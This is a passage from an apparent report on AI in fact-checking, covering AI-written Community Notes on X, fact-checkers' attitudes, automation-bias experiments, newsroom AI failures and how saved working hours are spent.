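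Over four weeks in June, the largest list of candidate posts contained about 683,000. The first model kept 117,000, and the system drafted notes for 77,000. It submitted notes on 9,000, and X displayed notes on 946 after volunteers rated them. The system screens less strictly when more users have requested a note on a post. This fits the rule for passing cases to people, because wrongly discarding a draft matters more when more people want the note.

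The Community Writer produced 52 per cent of displayed notes and received 22 per cent of all ratings. The other writers, both human and AI, needed nearly four times as many ratings for each displayed note. A note still needs about ten ratings before X will display it, and 71 per cent of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes go to notes that X never displays. Each of its displayed notes therefore requires at least 34 ratings, or about 17 minutes of volunteers' time if a rating takes half a minute.

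A newsroom doesn't have thousands of volunteers, and the volunteers' work saves journalists time only if the journalists would otherwise have checked the same posts. Ratings also measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is accurate.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, offer evidence from outside the company. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing raters all rated the AI notes more favourably on average, by about 10 percentage points among centrists. But X displayed 13 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones.

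Timing may explain much of this difference. X gave posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so human writers often submitted first and their notes collected more ratings. X's scoring method penalises notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which fact-checkers also struggle with.

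Indicator, a publication that made its own count of the notes, argues that power over Community Notes is passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, and that the way they set up their bots affects which topics and languages get notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts. Volunteers can reject bad notes, but their ratings can't supply missing ones. People still fill some of the gaps by writing notes themselves, and in June, 30 per cent of the posts with a displayed note had no AI note.

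### What fact-checkers will hand over

*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports interviews held between May and September 2025 with 29 fact-checkers from organisations working in 41 countries. The fact-checkers reported using AI to transcribe and summarise material, gather evidence and find earlier checks. They thought it could also draft Community Notes or combine several people's notes into one. But many did not want AI to publish notes without human oversight, and one said AI alone "should not decide what is true or false".

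They accepted crowdsourcing on similar terms. Volunteers could deal with simple claims, such as an old photograph presented as new, while professionals took those that were contested, needed expertise or could cause harm. Bozkurt and colleagues propose a system in which AI sorts the posts and helps with drafting, volunteers write quick notes and fact-checkers investigate the serious cases. This applies the rule about expected costs, using the stakes of the claim as a proxy for how serious an error would be. Nobody has yet tested the full system, and it would need AI to recognise a high-stakes claim before anyone had investigated it.

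A companion paper on the same 29 people, *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026), finds that practice varies widely. Some organisations have built their own systems, including chatbots that answer the public's questions about claims. A chatbot usually replies before a fact-checker could read the answer, so some organisations may already delegate more to software than the interviewees' general statements suggest.

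Other studies find a similar division of work. *Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe* (Cuartielles, 2026) is based on 20 interviews conducted in five countries in mid-2024. The organisations used AI mainly to monitor and collect material, and valued it for repetitive tasks such as transcription and translation. Only seven organisations had built their own tools, partly because money was short and jobs were insecure. *Fact-checking: between efficiency and control* (Fengler, 2026) reports on research that compared interviews with the written guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations. The guidelines require human oversight and often forbid automated production of content.

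Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén interviewed 17 professionals at the four Nordic fact-checking organisations for *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating* (2024). The interviewees saw AI as a helper, not a replacement for the whole process. The paper also cites earlier research showing that using many separate tools adds to fact-checkers' workload, and that tools for the same task often give different results. *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024), which studied 38 people at 29 organisations, stresses that producing verified information with AI takes a lot of human labour.

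Fact-checkers have professional reasons to insist on human verdicts, and Fengler notes that this insistence also defends their authority. Most of these interviews took place in 2024 and 2025, before agents could do the kind of research Caulfield describes. Fact-checkers who have since tried better tools may be willing to delegate more.

### What would make review quicker

The ten professionals Warren and colleagues interviewed in 2024 wanted different explanations for different tasks. Six used tools to find claims, and most of those interviewed cared little about how such tools worked. A bad suggestion caused them little trouble, and they could compare several tools.

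They wanted more detail about the evidence, including which sources the software had checked, what search terms it had used and why it had classed a document as relevant. An American investigative journalist said she would still click through to every source to check that it supported the software's answer. A link to the exact passage would make this quicker than a link to a 200-page report.

They were most demanding about verdicts. Several didn't know how to interpret a confidence score, and one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" A Polish fact-checker said that a bare score of 70 per cent would make him more sceptical. He would welcome a score with a reason, such as that the main evidence was a report by a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. The number alone gave him nothing to check, but with a reason like that he could look for a better source.

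Technical detail didn't necessarily help. The American journalist had used a tool that linked to a 20-page academic paper about deep learning, which she thought no journalist would understand. She wanted the tool explained in terms of journalists' own work, for example that it had searched all of a person's tweets from the past 12 months and then filtered them by certain keywords. Seven of the ten also wanted to know where a system came from and what data it was trained on, partly to judge whether it would work in their language or with local accents.

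Fact-checkers have to explain their work to readers. One Polish fact-checker wanted readers to be able to follow every step, down to the page number in a database. Another avoided paid AI detectors because readers couldn't use them to repeat the check. A tool that saves the newsroom time may be unsuitable if the fact-checker can't show how it reached its answer.

Some newer systems keep the kind of record fact-checkers asked for. *GauntletScore* describes a system that breaks a check into questions and stores each answer with its source. A fixed formula then combines the answers, starting from even odds that the claim is right and limiting how far any one answer can move the result. A reviewer who doubts the verdict can open the answer that seems wrong and read the source passage. This could shorten the review considerably, although the record can't show a document the system never found.

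A written explanation is less reliable if a language model composes it afterwards. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed would accept a simplified account they could pass on to readers, even if it didn't match the tool's inner workings. The American journalist worried that the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". If the tool listed searches it had never run, she would have to do them herself.

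## When journalists trust the software too much

Human review protects a newsroom only if reviewers notice the machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, without enough checking. Researchers have found it in aviation and other work where people monitor automatic systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it persists with newer AI tools, including some that help doctors diagnose patients. Automation bias also makes time savings look bigger than they are. A reviewer who skims a proposed verdict in two minutes seems to have saved an hour, but the newsroom may lose several hours if the verdict is wrong.

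### Accepting errors and missing them

Automation bias leads to two errors. One is accepting a wrong output, as when an editor publishes a false verdict because the machine's explanation was convincing. The other is missing something because the software didn't flag it, as when a picture desk runs a fake because a detector gave it a low score. *From Trust to Truth* (2025), which draws on the experience of fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine, reports that AI tools are usually right about the items they flag but often overlook falsehoods a person would easily catch. A flag from such a tool is therefore more reliable than the absence of one.

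Fact-checkers working from a ranked list of claims can see its bad suggestions but not the claims it missed. If a minister's false statement is ranked 400th and a fact-checker reads the top 50, nothing on the screen looks wrong. The fact-checker can estimate the list's precision by counting the bad suggestions, but to estimate its recall, someone has to read sentences the list left out. Editors complained to Duke about irrelevant claims because they had to read them, but they couldn't complain about claims they never saw. If a developer responds to such complaints by raising the threshold for listing a claim, there will be fewer complaints, but the tool will miss more claims.

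Reviewers may also become less watchful as a tool improves. If each check takes five minutes and one output in ten is wrong, a reviewer finds a mistake for every 50 minutes of work. If one in 200 is wrong, finding one takes nearly 17 hours, and skimming starts to seem reasonable. A newsroom can then publish as many errors with a better tool as with a worse one. Suppose ten of every 100 outputs are wrong and reviewers catch eight, so two are published. If a new version gets only four wrong, but reviewers have come to expect good work and catch only two, the newsroom still publishes two errors.

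Experiments support parts of this explanation. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, showed people an AI system's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. When the estimate was 100 per cent, people spent about 40 per cent less time on the statement than when it was 50 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another experiment, in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra effort or they had a favourable view of AI.

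### Experiments on checking claims with AI

For *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group of 16 saw only the claims, and the other four groups each got a different kind of help. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, an early version of ChatGPT, whose verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of claims that people judged correctly.

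| What people saw | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87 | 35 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and explanation together | 87 | 43 |

People judged 74 per cent of claims correctly with explanations and 73 per cent with passages, compared with 59 per cent when they saw only the claim. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they probably hadn't noticed a problem. A newsroom that measured only speed and average accuracy would have concluded that explanations saved 60 per cent of the time without reducing accuracy.

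Better models give wrong explanations less often, which favours explanations over passages. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time and people reacted as they did in this experiment, they would judge about 84 per cent of claims correctly with explanations and 78 per cent with passages. They would still accept about two-thirds of the model's mistakes, and perhaps more if its good record made them less careful.

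In a larger experiment from the same period, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*). GPT-3.5 identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but of the 20 true ones, it called four false and gave no clear answer on 13. Its fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Belief in the true headlines it had called false fell by about 13 percentage points, and belief in the false ones on which it gave no clear answer rose by 9. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points.

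More recent work has used better models and varied what people see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

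They then examined the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, on which the assistant was right only about 60 per cent of the time. When its verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and quotations judged 79 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 71 per cent for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86 per cent when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Over all 280 sentences, the search results and quotations alone improved accuracy significantly, while the fuller help did not.

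People can also trust a model too little. In the second stage of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had about 2,000 Americans judge statements taken from Wikipedia, with Google available and a payment for each right answer. Without AI, they were right 68.9 per cent of the time. With an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, this rose to 72.3 per cent, slightly less than the 73.3 per cent GPT-4o achieved alone. They spent less time when the estimate was confident, but they overruled the estimates too often, mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. In the first stage, 29 per cent of the statements that people called definitely false were true.

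These results are compatible, because people can accept a model's mistakes and also reject some of its correct answers. The format may also matter, since Agarwal and colleagues showed people only a number, while the participants who relied too heavily on AI in the other experiments usually saw a written explanation. Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance when a verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score, but not when people saw the verdict alone.

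Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a similar pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, which used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI on many kinds of task. They report Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The researchers' earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found a g of −0.23 on the same comparison, for mostly older kinds of AI.

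The participants in all four fact-checking experiments were lay people, not journalists. A crowdworker who wants to finish quickly has less reason to be careful than a fact-checker whose employer will publish the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found signs that having a stake in the task reduces automation bias. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker bias, or none. A professional fact-checker with time to work would therefore probably do better than the 35 per cent accuracy in Si and colleagues' experiment. A reporter on deadline who knows little about the subject may come closer to that figure.

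### People make mistakes without AI too

A fact-checker's errors with AI help matter only relative to the errors the same person would have made alone. In Jain and colleagues' first test, lay people working alone judged 75 per cent of 1,918 sentences correctly, while the AI got 88 per cent right. *CANDY* (2025), which tested people on Chinese misinformation, found that help from a language model raised accuracy at every level of education. People with a model also did better than people with web search, and people with both did best.

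Keeping a person in charge of every decision may make results worse. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol alone was right on 86.4 per cent of the statements. The researchers predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent if people saw the model's estimate but made every decision, and would be 86.7 per cent if people decided only the 14 per cent of statements on which the model's confidence was lowest. The model's true accuracy is probably higher than measured, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the dataset.

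That prediction assumes that people would respond to the new model as they did to GPT-4o. It also concerns lay people and neutral statements from Wikipedia, where every mistake counts the same. A fact-checking organisation has trained staff, and at Full Fact at least three people see every piece before publication. A newsroom should compare software plus review with its usual process, including a colleague's edit, allowing the same time for each. It should also look at the kinds of mistakes each produces, because fact-checkers who would probably make different mistakes working alone will all make the same one if they accept the same wrong answer from a model.

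### Failures of review in newsrooms

The best-known newsroom failures come from using AI to write articles, not to check facts, but they show how human review can fail. In January 2023 the American technology site CNET corrected 41 of 77 articles it had produced with AI, most of them explaining personal finance. One article told readers that $10,000 in an account paying 3 per cent a year would earn $10,300 in the first year. The correct figure is $300, and anyone who had done the sum would have noticed the error. CNET had told readers that its editors reviewed and fact-checked the articles, but their review missed the errors.

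In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist, although most of the supposed authors were real. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and had not checked it. The list appeared in a supplement from an outside company, and the newspaper's journalists did not review it before publication. Each organisation may have assumed that another had checked it.

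Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, suggest that smaller failures may be common. They ran newly published newspaper articles through the detector Pangram, which labelled about 9 per cent as partly or wholly AI-generated. The labelled articles were 8.2 times as likely as the others to contain made-up claims. AI may not have caused all of the difference, because its use was more common at small local newspapers, which may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes. Pangram will also have mislabelled some articles, and two of the researchers founded the company that makes it. But if the result is even roughly right, newsrooms are publishing invented material that a careful reviewer should have caught.

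The local journalists in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) planned to use AI to validate leads and sources because they expected future models to be more accurate. They may be right, but if a reporter uses AI to check a draft that AI also wrote, two models trained on similar material may share a mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

### Slower effects on what newsrooms check

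Software can also influence which claims journalists check. The newsletter How Journalism Thinks argues that automated checking favours short, direct statements that software can compare with a record, and is more likely to miss claims that mislead by implication, framing or omission. The newsletter attributes this to unnamed research, but the argument fits Hyben and colleagues' finding that models tended to miss implicit and sarcastic claims. For example, software could flag a politician's statement that crime "rose by 10 per cent" but miss a rival's hint at the same thing.

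Developers often train classifiers on claims that fact-checkers have chosen before. If fact-checkers choose mostly from the software's list, the next version will learn from choices that the current version has already narrowed, and the range of claims could narrow further over time. Claims that journalists find by other means keep some variety in the training data, which is a reason to continue ordinary monitoring even when the list is good.

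Software may also treat speakers unequally. *Attacks by Content* (2025) cites a study in which journalists rated claims by male sources as more credible than claims by female sources, and warns that common fact-checking datasets probably contain the same bias. A model trained on such data might rate women's claims as less credible or give too little weight to evidence from women. The risk is plausible, but the paper did not measure it in any newsroom tool.

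When a tool finds no match or no evidence, this means less in Urdu than in English, because the tool has less to search. Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi, an investigative journalist whose newsroom covers Nigeria, said at the Reuters Institute conference that AI was less useful in rural and underserved areas, where reliable government data are scarce, and that it "cannot give you data that is not already available". Someone still has to go to these areas to gather it. An editor in London who is used to a tool's results in English might take a lack of results about a Nigerian village as a sign that nothing has happened there.

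### Skills and dependence on a supplier

Junior staff also learn to recognise a weak source or a misleading statistic by doing routine tasks. If software does that work, they may later have to review its output without having learned to do it themselves. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study improved with practice. Their individual accuracy without AI help rose from 75 to 83 per cent between the first and third rounds, although some had used the assistant in between.

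*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people learn from an AI helper. Over four weeks, 67 lay people judged whether news pictures and headlines were real, discussed them with GPT-4o and then judged new ones alone. Accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher with the AI's help than before it. But unaided accuracy on the new items, straight after the AI session, was 15 points lower in week four than in week one, and almost all of the drop came from fake items.

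This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it seems. People's accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the AI, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. They may have done worse at the end of a session because they were tired or had got used to having help a few minutes earlier. Everyone in the study used the AI, so there was no comparison group, and none of them was a trainee journalist. The results give good reason to think that talking to the AI taught people little, but much less reason to think that it made them permanently worse.

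Lost skills would matter most if a newsroom also lost the software. The Arab fact-checkers who lost access to Full Fact's tools in 2025 went back to manual work, which they had been doing only two years before. After ten years with the tools, an organisation might have no one left who knew how to check claims manually, and it might have cut the posts. Newsrooms that rely on the same supplier also share its blind spots. Two fact-checkers using the same ranked list are likely to miss the same claim, which a competitor with its own methods can catch.

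### How well the remedies work

The evidence best supports showing reviewers sources instead of a verdict. This avoided over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' experiment and greatly reduced the damage from wrong answers in Si and colleagues' experiment. However, reading the source passages took two and a half times as long as reading ChatGPT's explanation. A tool can save time by picking out the relevant passages. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a full document, selected passages or an AI explanation. Using the passages was faster than using the full document, with comparable accuracy. Using the explanations was also fast, but people relied on them too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long.

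Reviewers also have to look at the sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite an earlier study in which people clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. In their own experiment, they showed 208 crowdworkers the evidence on the same page as a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small AI model, and asked them to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. The crowdworkers rated the evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used it less when they also had a written explanation.

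The pilot for that experiment suggests that deadlines may affect how much people rely on the AI. When people had unlimited time to decide whether a claim was true, they often focused on the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim, partly to make the task more realistic. Only three people had taken part at that point, so this is weak evidence at most.

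Sources are only a partial remedy. They can't help much if the tool didn't find the document that settles the claim. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the passages contained all the necessary evidence for about four claims in five, and people did worse on the rest. The benefit may also fade with experience. By the third round of Jain and colleagues' study, when the raters were more practised, showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall. Professional fact-checkers are more practised still, so seeing a verdict may help them little and could make them less accurate.

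Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining separate human and AI judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice, so that a persuasive explanation can't influence the human judgement. But a fact-checker who reaches a verdict first must do the whole check by hand, which loses most of the time the software would save. A newsroom could still use the method for its riskiest claims, or for one check in twenty to see how often people and software disagree.

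Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest dividing the cases between AI and people as a less laborious alternative. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, accuracy was 74.9 per cent. It was 74.7 per cent when the people never saw the AI's estimates. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, but the comparison was exploratory and other differences between the studies may explain the result. Fact-checkers who won't let software publish verdicts could use it to find documents and have a person judge them.

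To find out what a tool misses, a newsroom can check a random sample of the items it did not flag. The case for this rests on arithmetic more than on experiments, and the arithmetic is discouraging for ranked lists. Take again a day with 300,000 sentences, 300 of them worth checking, and a list of 50. At least 250 good claims are missing from the list. A random sample of 1,000 unlisted sentences would take nearly three hours to read and would contain, on average, about one of them. Finding none in a larger sample would not be very reassuring either. If a random sample of *n* items contains no misses, the true rate could still be as high as about:

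3 ÷ *n* (with 95 per cent confidence)

For a sample of 3,000 sentences, that is 0.1 per cent, or 300 sentences a day. A newsroom would learn more per hour by reading the claims just below the cut-off, where misses are likely to be more common, or by reading one whole transcript each week and comparing it with the list. It could also record good claims that the tool missed but readers, rivals or its own staff found. How Journalism Thinks recommends reviewing such misses as seriously as published errors. Random samples work better for outputs that are wrong more often. If 5 per cent of a tool's approved summaries contain a mistake, a sample of 100 should include about five of them.

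There is less evidence for naming a responsible editor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things, but gives no figure for the effect. A named editor might have prevented the Sun-Times failure, because nobody in the newsroom had the job of reading the supplement. It might not have helped at CNET, where editors already reviewed the articles. Agarwal and colleagues paid people 35 cents for each right answer, but those people still put in less effort when the AI was confident. An editor who is responsible for 40 summaries a day but has time to read only ten properly will probably behave similarly.

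Newsrooms can also make it easier to reject a machine's output. In the experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected fewer mistakes when each correction took extra work. A reviewer who doubts a proposed verdict but has to write a replacement is tempted to accept it. A button that sends the claim back for a manual check would remove that temptation, though someone would then need time to do the check.

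## Where the saved hours go

When software saves a fact-checker an hour, even after allowing for careful review, someone has to decide how to use that hour. This is often an editor, but it may be the fact-checker, the publisher or the funder.

An hour saved by machine learning can go to an investigation, but it can also go elsewhere. The most obvious use is more fact-checking, since a team that finds claims faster can check more of them, watch more channels or publish sooner. The hour can also go to other routine work, such as rewriting a press release or cutting a video for social media. Some of it may go to tasks that exist only because of the software, such as choosing tools, updating keyword lists and writing rules for their use. A publisher can reduce staff costs by not replacing someone who leaves, and a fact-checker who has been working late can go home on time.

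Automation frees journalists for investigative work only if they spend the saved hours on it, and investigations compete with every other use of that time. The other uses aren't wasteful, since readers may gain more from 20 extra fact-checks than from one investigation that comes to nothing.

### From twelve hours to one

The time freed for investigations depends on how many hours the software saves after review, what share of those hours the newsroom keeps, and what share of the kept hours goes to investigations. For example, suppose a small team spends 12 hours a week monitoring the media, and software saves 6 of them after review. If the newsroom keeps 70 per cent of the saved time and loses the rest to staff cuts and shorter days, 4.2 hours remain. If the editor gives a quarter of those hours to investigations, the team gains about one hour a week for that work.

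12 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 1.05 hours a week

Over 48 working weeks, that comes to about 50 hours, or a little more than one full-time week a year. The percentages are invented, but they allow us to compare the effect of better software with that of a different decision by the editor.

| What changes | Hours a week for investigations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.05 |
| The newsroom keeps all the time it saves | 1.5 |
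| The software saves all 12 hours and needs no review | 2.1 |
| The editor gives investigations half of the time kept | 2.1 |
| The editor gives investigations all of the time kept | 4.2 |

In this example, giving investigations half of the kept time instead of a quarter would help them at least as much as perfect software would. The result also depends heavily on the guesses. If the software saved 25 per cent of the time, the newsroom kept 40 per cent of that saving and the editor gave 10 per cent of the kept time to investigations, they would gain seven minutes a week. If those shares were 75, 90 and 50 per cent, the gain would be about four hours a week.

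The calculation already includes the time spent reviewing each output, but not the time spent maintaining the tool, which reduces the total further. If maintenance takes someone two hours a week, only four of the six saved hours remain, and 42 minutes of that time goes to investigations.

### Earnings reports and the demand for more stories

In 2014 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began using software to turn companies' quarterly results into short news stories. The software filled in templates and did not use machine learning. AP's reporters had been writing about 300 of these stories a quarter, and the software was soon producing more than 3,000. AP estimated that this freed about a fifth of the time its reporters had spent covering earnings, and said it wanted them to do more journalism and less data processing.

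Roughly nine in ten of the automated stories saved no time, because reporters hadn't been writing them before. AP used the software mainly to cover far more companies. Its estimate of a fifth is evidence that some reporters gained time, but it doesn't show how they spent it. A business reporter might have looked into a company's accounts or written another short story about a different company.

Felix Simon heard about a similar system while researching Columbia Journalism Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024). Between July 2021 and September 2023 he interviewed 134 people at 35 news organisations in the United States, Britain and Germany, along with 36 outside experts. One organisation's software extracted the main points from companies' financial statements. An editor who had helped build it said it gave journalists time to look at the context of a surprise announcement,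 such as a chief executive's departure over sexual harassment. Looking into that context is more demanding than copying out figures, but it is still daily news reporting.

Another editor, from Britain, gave a less encouraging answer for journalists hoping to do investigative work. The editor said AI had freed journalists' time and reassured those afraid of losing their jobs that "We've got more journalism for you to do."

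Almost everyone Simon interviewed said AI saved a lot of time on transcription. A German editor used to need three or four hours to type up an hour-long interview and now needed about 15 minutes. Some of that saving may disappear later, because typing out an interview also helps a journalist get to know the material. One journalist described using the saved time to watch something else or write another story, so in that case, at least, automation led to more output.

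Simon compares this with the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Applied to a newsroom, the arithmetic is:

hours freed = (old number of stories × old time per story) − (new number of stories × new time per story)

If ten stories take an hour each and software halves the time, the newsroom saves five hours. If the editor then asks for 15 stories, two and a half of those hours are left. If the editor asks for 20, none are left, even though each story still takes half as long as before.

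Simon concludes that new demands are as likely as deeper journalism to fill the saved time. He bases this on interviews, not measured hours, and acknowledges that people may describe their own work inaccurately. His sample contains no local newspapers. He first recruited people who worked on or with AI, who might be expected to speak well of it, so their doubts carry some weight. Some managers conceded that AI could replace certain jobs in the medium to long term, which would reduce the share of the saved time that a newsroom keeps.

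### What British journalists say about their time

*AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms*, published by the Reuters Institute in November 2025, covers a larger and more representative group. Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher surveyed 1,004 British journalists between August and November 2024. They defined AI broadly enough to include simple rule-based automation.

Only 12 per cent of these journalists used AI at least once a month for fact-checking, verification or assessing sources, while 49 per cent used it that often to transcribe or caption recordings. Journalists who worked in one main newsroom also answered a question about what the newsroom used AI for, apart from their own use. Only 4 per cent named fact-checking and 9 per cent named media monitoring, while 28 per cent didn't know. The survey is therefore better evidence about AI in journalism generally than about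 fact-checking software.

Thurman and colleagues then asked how journalists felt about their mix of work. "Low-level tasks" included cleaning data and transcribing. "Complex and creative tasks" included in-depth interviews, interactive storytelling and investigations. The table gives percentages of each group.

| How often they use AI | Do low-level tasks too often | Do complex tasks too rarely | Do complex tasks about the right amount | Do complex tasks too often |
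|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 59 | 31 | 55 | 13 |
| 1–4 times a week | 50 | 29 | 56 | 15 |
| 1–3 times a month | 48 | 36 | 54 | 9 |
| Less than once a month | 36 | 33 | 55 | 11 |
| Never | 37 | 29 | 66 | 6 |

Journalists who use AI daily are 22 percentage points more likely to complain about dull work than those who never use it, the opposite of what we would expect if AI had largely taken over that work. Only 96 journalists in this part of the survey used AI daily, so the gap could be about 11 points larger or smaller, but it is too big to be due to sampling chance.

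Almost the same share of daily AI users and non-users said they did complex work too rarely, 31 per cent and 29 per cent. Non-users were more likely to be satisfied with the amount they did, by 66 per cent to 55, but most of that gap comes from daily users who said they did too *much*. The survey gives no sign that AI has freed time for investigations, or good evidence that it has left less time for them. The question also covered long interviews and interactive graphics, so the results can't be separated out for investigations.

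Thurman and colleagues offer two explanations for the complaints about low-level tasks. Using AI may create new chores, such as cleaning data, writing prompts and checking output, or journalists who already had too many chores may have turned to AI to reduce them. The survey questioned each journalist only once, so it can't show which came first. A daily user who now complains of too much transcription might have complained more before getting the software.

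Differences between jobs may also explain part of the gap. Forty-three per cent of business journalists used AI at least weekly, compared with 21 per cent of lifestyle journalists. Business journalists work with more data, so they might do more data cleaning with or without AI. Journalists who produced work in five or more formats, such as text, audio and video, were more likely to use AI than those who worked in one.

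*Gulf between AI journalism hype and concerns at the coalface revealed* (Ponsford, 2025) quotes Neil Thurman as saying that AI "may be adding chores, as well as removing them". That is a fair reading of the figures. The article goes further and suggests that the heaviest users enjoyed their jobs the least. But the two questions were about how journalists divide their time, and someone can enjoy a job while wanting to do less transcription.

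To learn whether AI changes how journalists divide their time, researchers would have to follow the same journalists before and after they got a tool. Better still, a newsroom could give the tool to half its staff at random and record how both halves spent the next six months.

### What Danish workers did with the time

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked what people did with the time that AI chatbots saved them, which the British survey did not cover. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed especially useful, including journalism, software development, teaching and law. Denmark's national statistics office linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

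The table compares journalists with everyone in the survey.

| | Journalists | All 11 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Users who say chatbots save them any time | 67% | 76% |
| Average time saved, as a share of working hours | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Users who say chatbots make their job more satisfying | 13% | 20% |
| *Among those who save time:* | | |
| Use it for other tasks | 85% | 85% |
| Spend longer on the same task | 29% | 29% |
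| Take more breaks | 5% | 7% |
| Have more leisure | 7% | 6% |

A saving of 2.5 per cent is one hour in a 40-hour week. The estimate is rough because people chose a range, such as 15 to 60 minutes per day of use, and Humlum and Vestergaard counted everyone in that range as saving 37.5 minutes. They then adjusted for how often each person used a chatbot. The survey included only about 325 journalists, not all of whom used chatbots, so small differences between journalists and other workers may be due to chance.

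The 85 per cent figure is the closest either survey comes to measuring directly where the saved time goes, and it suggests that little of that time becomes leisure. But it is a share of people, not of hours. Respondents could give several answers (the journalists' add up to about 126 per cent), so someone who moved five minutes to another task and spent the rest on the original one would count in the 85 per cent.

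The figure also does not show what the other tasks were. Requesting court records and writing picture captions would both count as "other tasks". If the average user spent the whole hour saved each week on newsroom work, and a quarter of it on investigations, investigative work would gain 15 minutes per user per week.

Chatbots had created some of the tasks. About 8 per cent of users reported entirely new tasks where employers had not promoted chatbots, compared with about 17 per cent where employers encouraged use, offered training or provided a chatbot. Across all occupations, 35 per cent of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI output or making sure that its use met ethical and legal standards, and about 26 per cent was fitting the tools into existing work. Journalists' new tasks included checking and editing AI-generated text.

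About 4 per cent of people who had never used a chatbot at work also acquired new tasks. The figure was 10 per cent among teachers, whose new tasks were mostly watching for and responding to students' use of AI. Editors who screen freelancers' articles for AI writing are in a similar position. Calculating the time a newsroom's own tools save would leave out this work.

Humlum and Vestergaard also looked for changes in pay and recorded hours. People who use chatbots differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups once would be misleading. The researchers compared how each group's pay and hours changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022:

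effect = change among users − change among similar non-users

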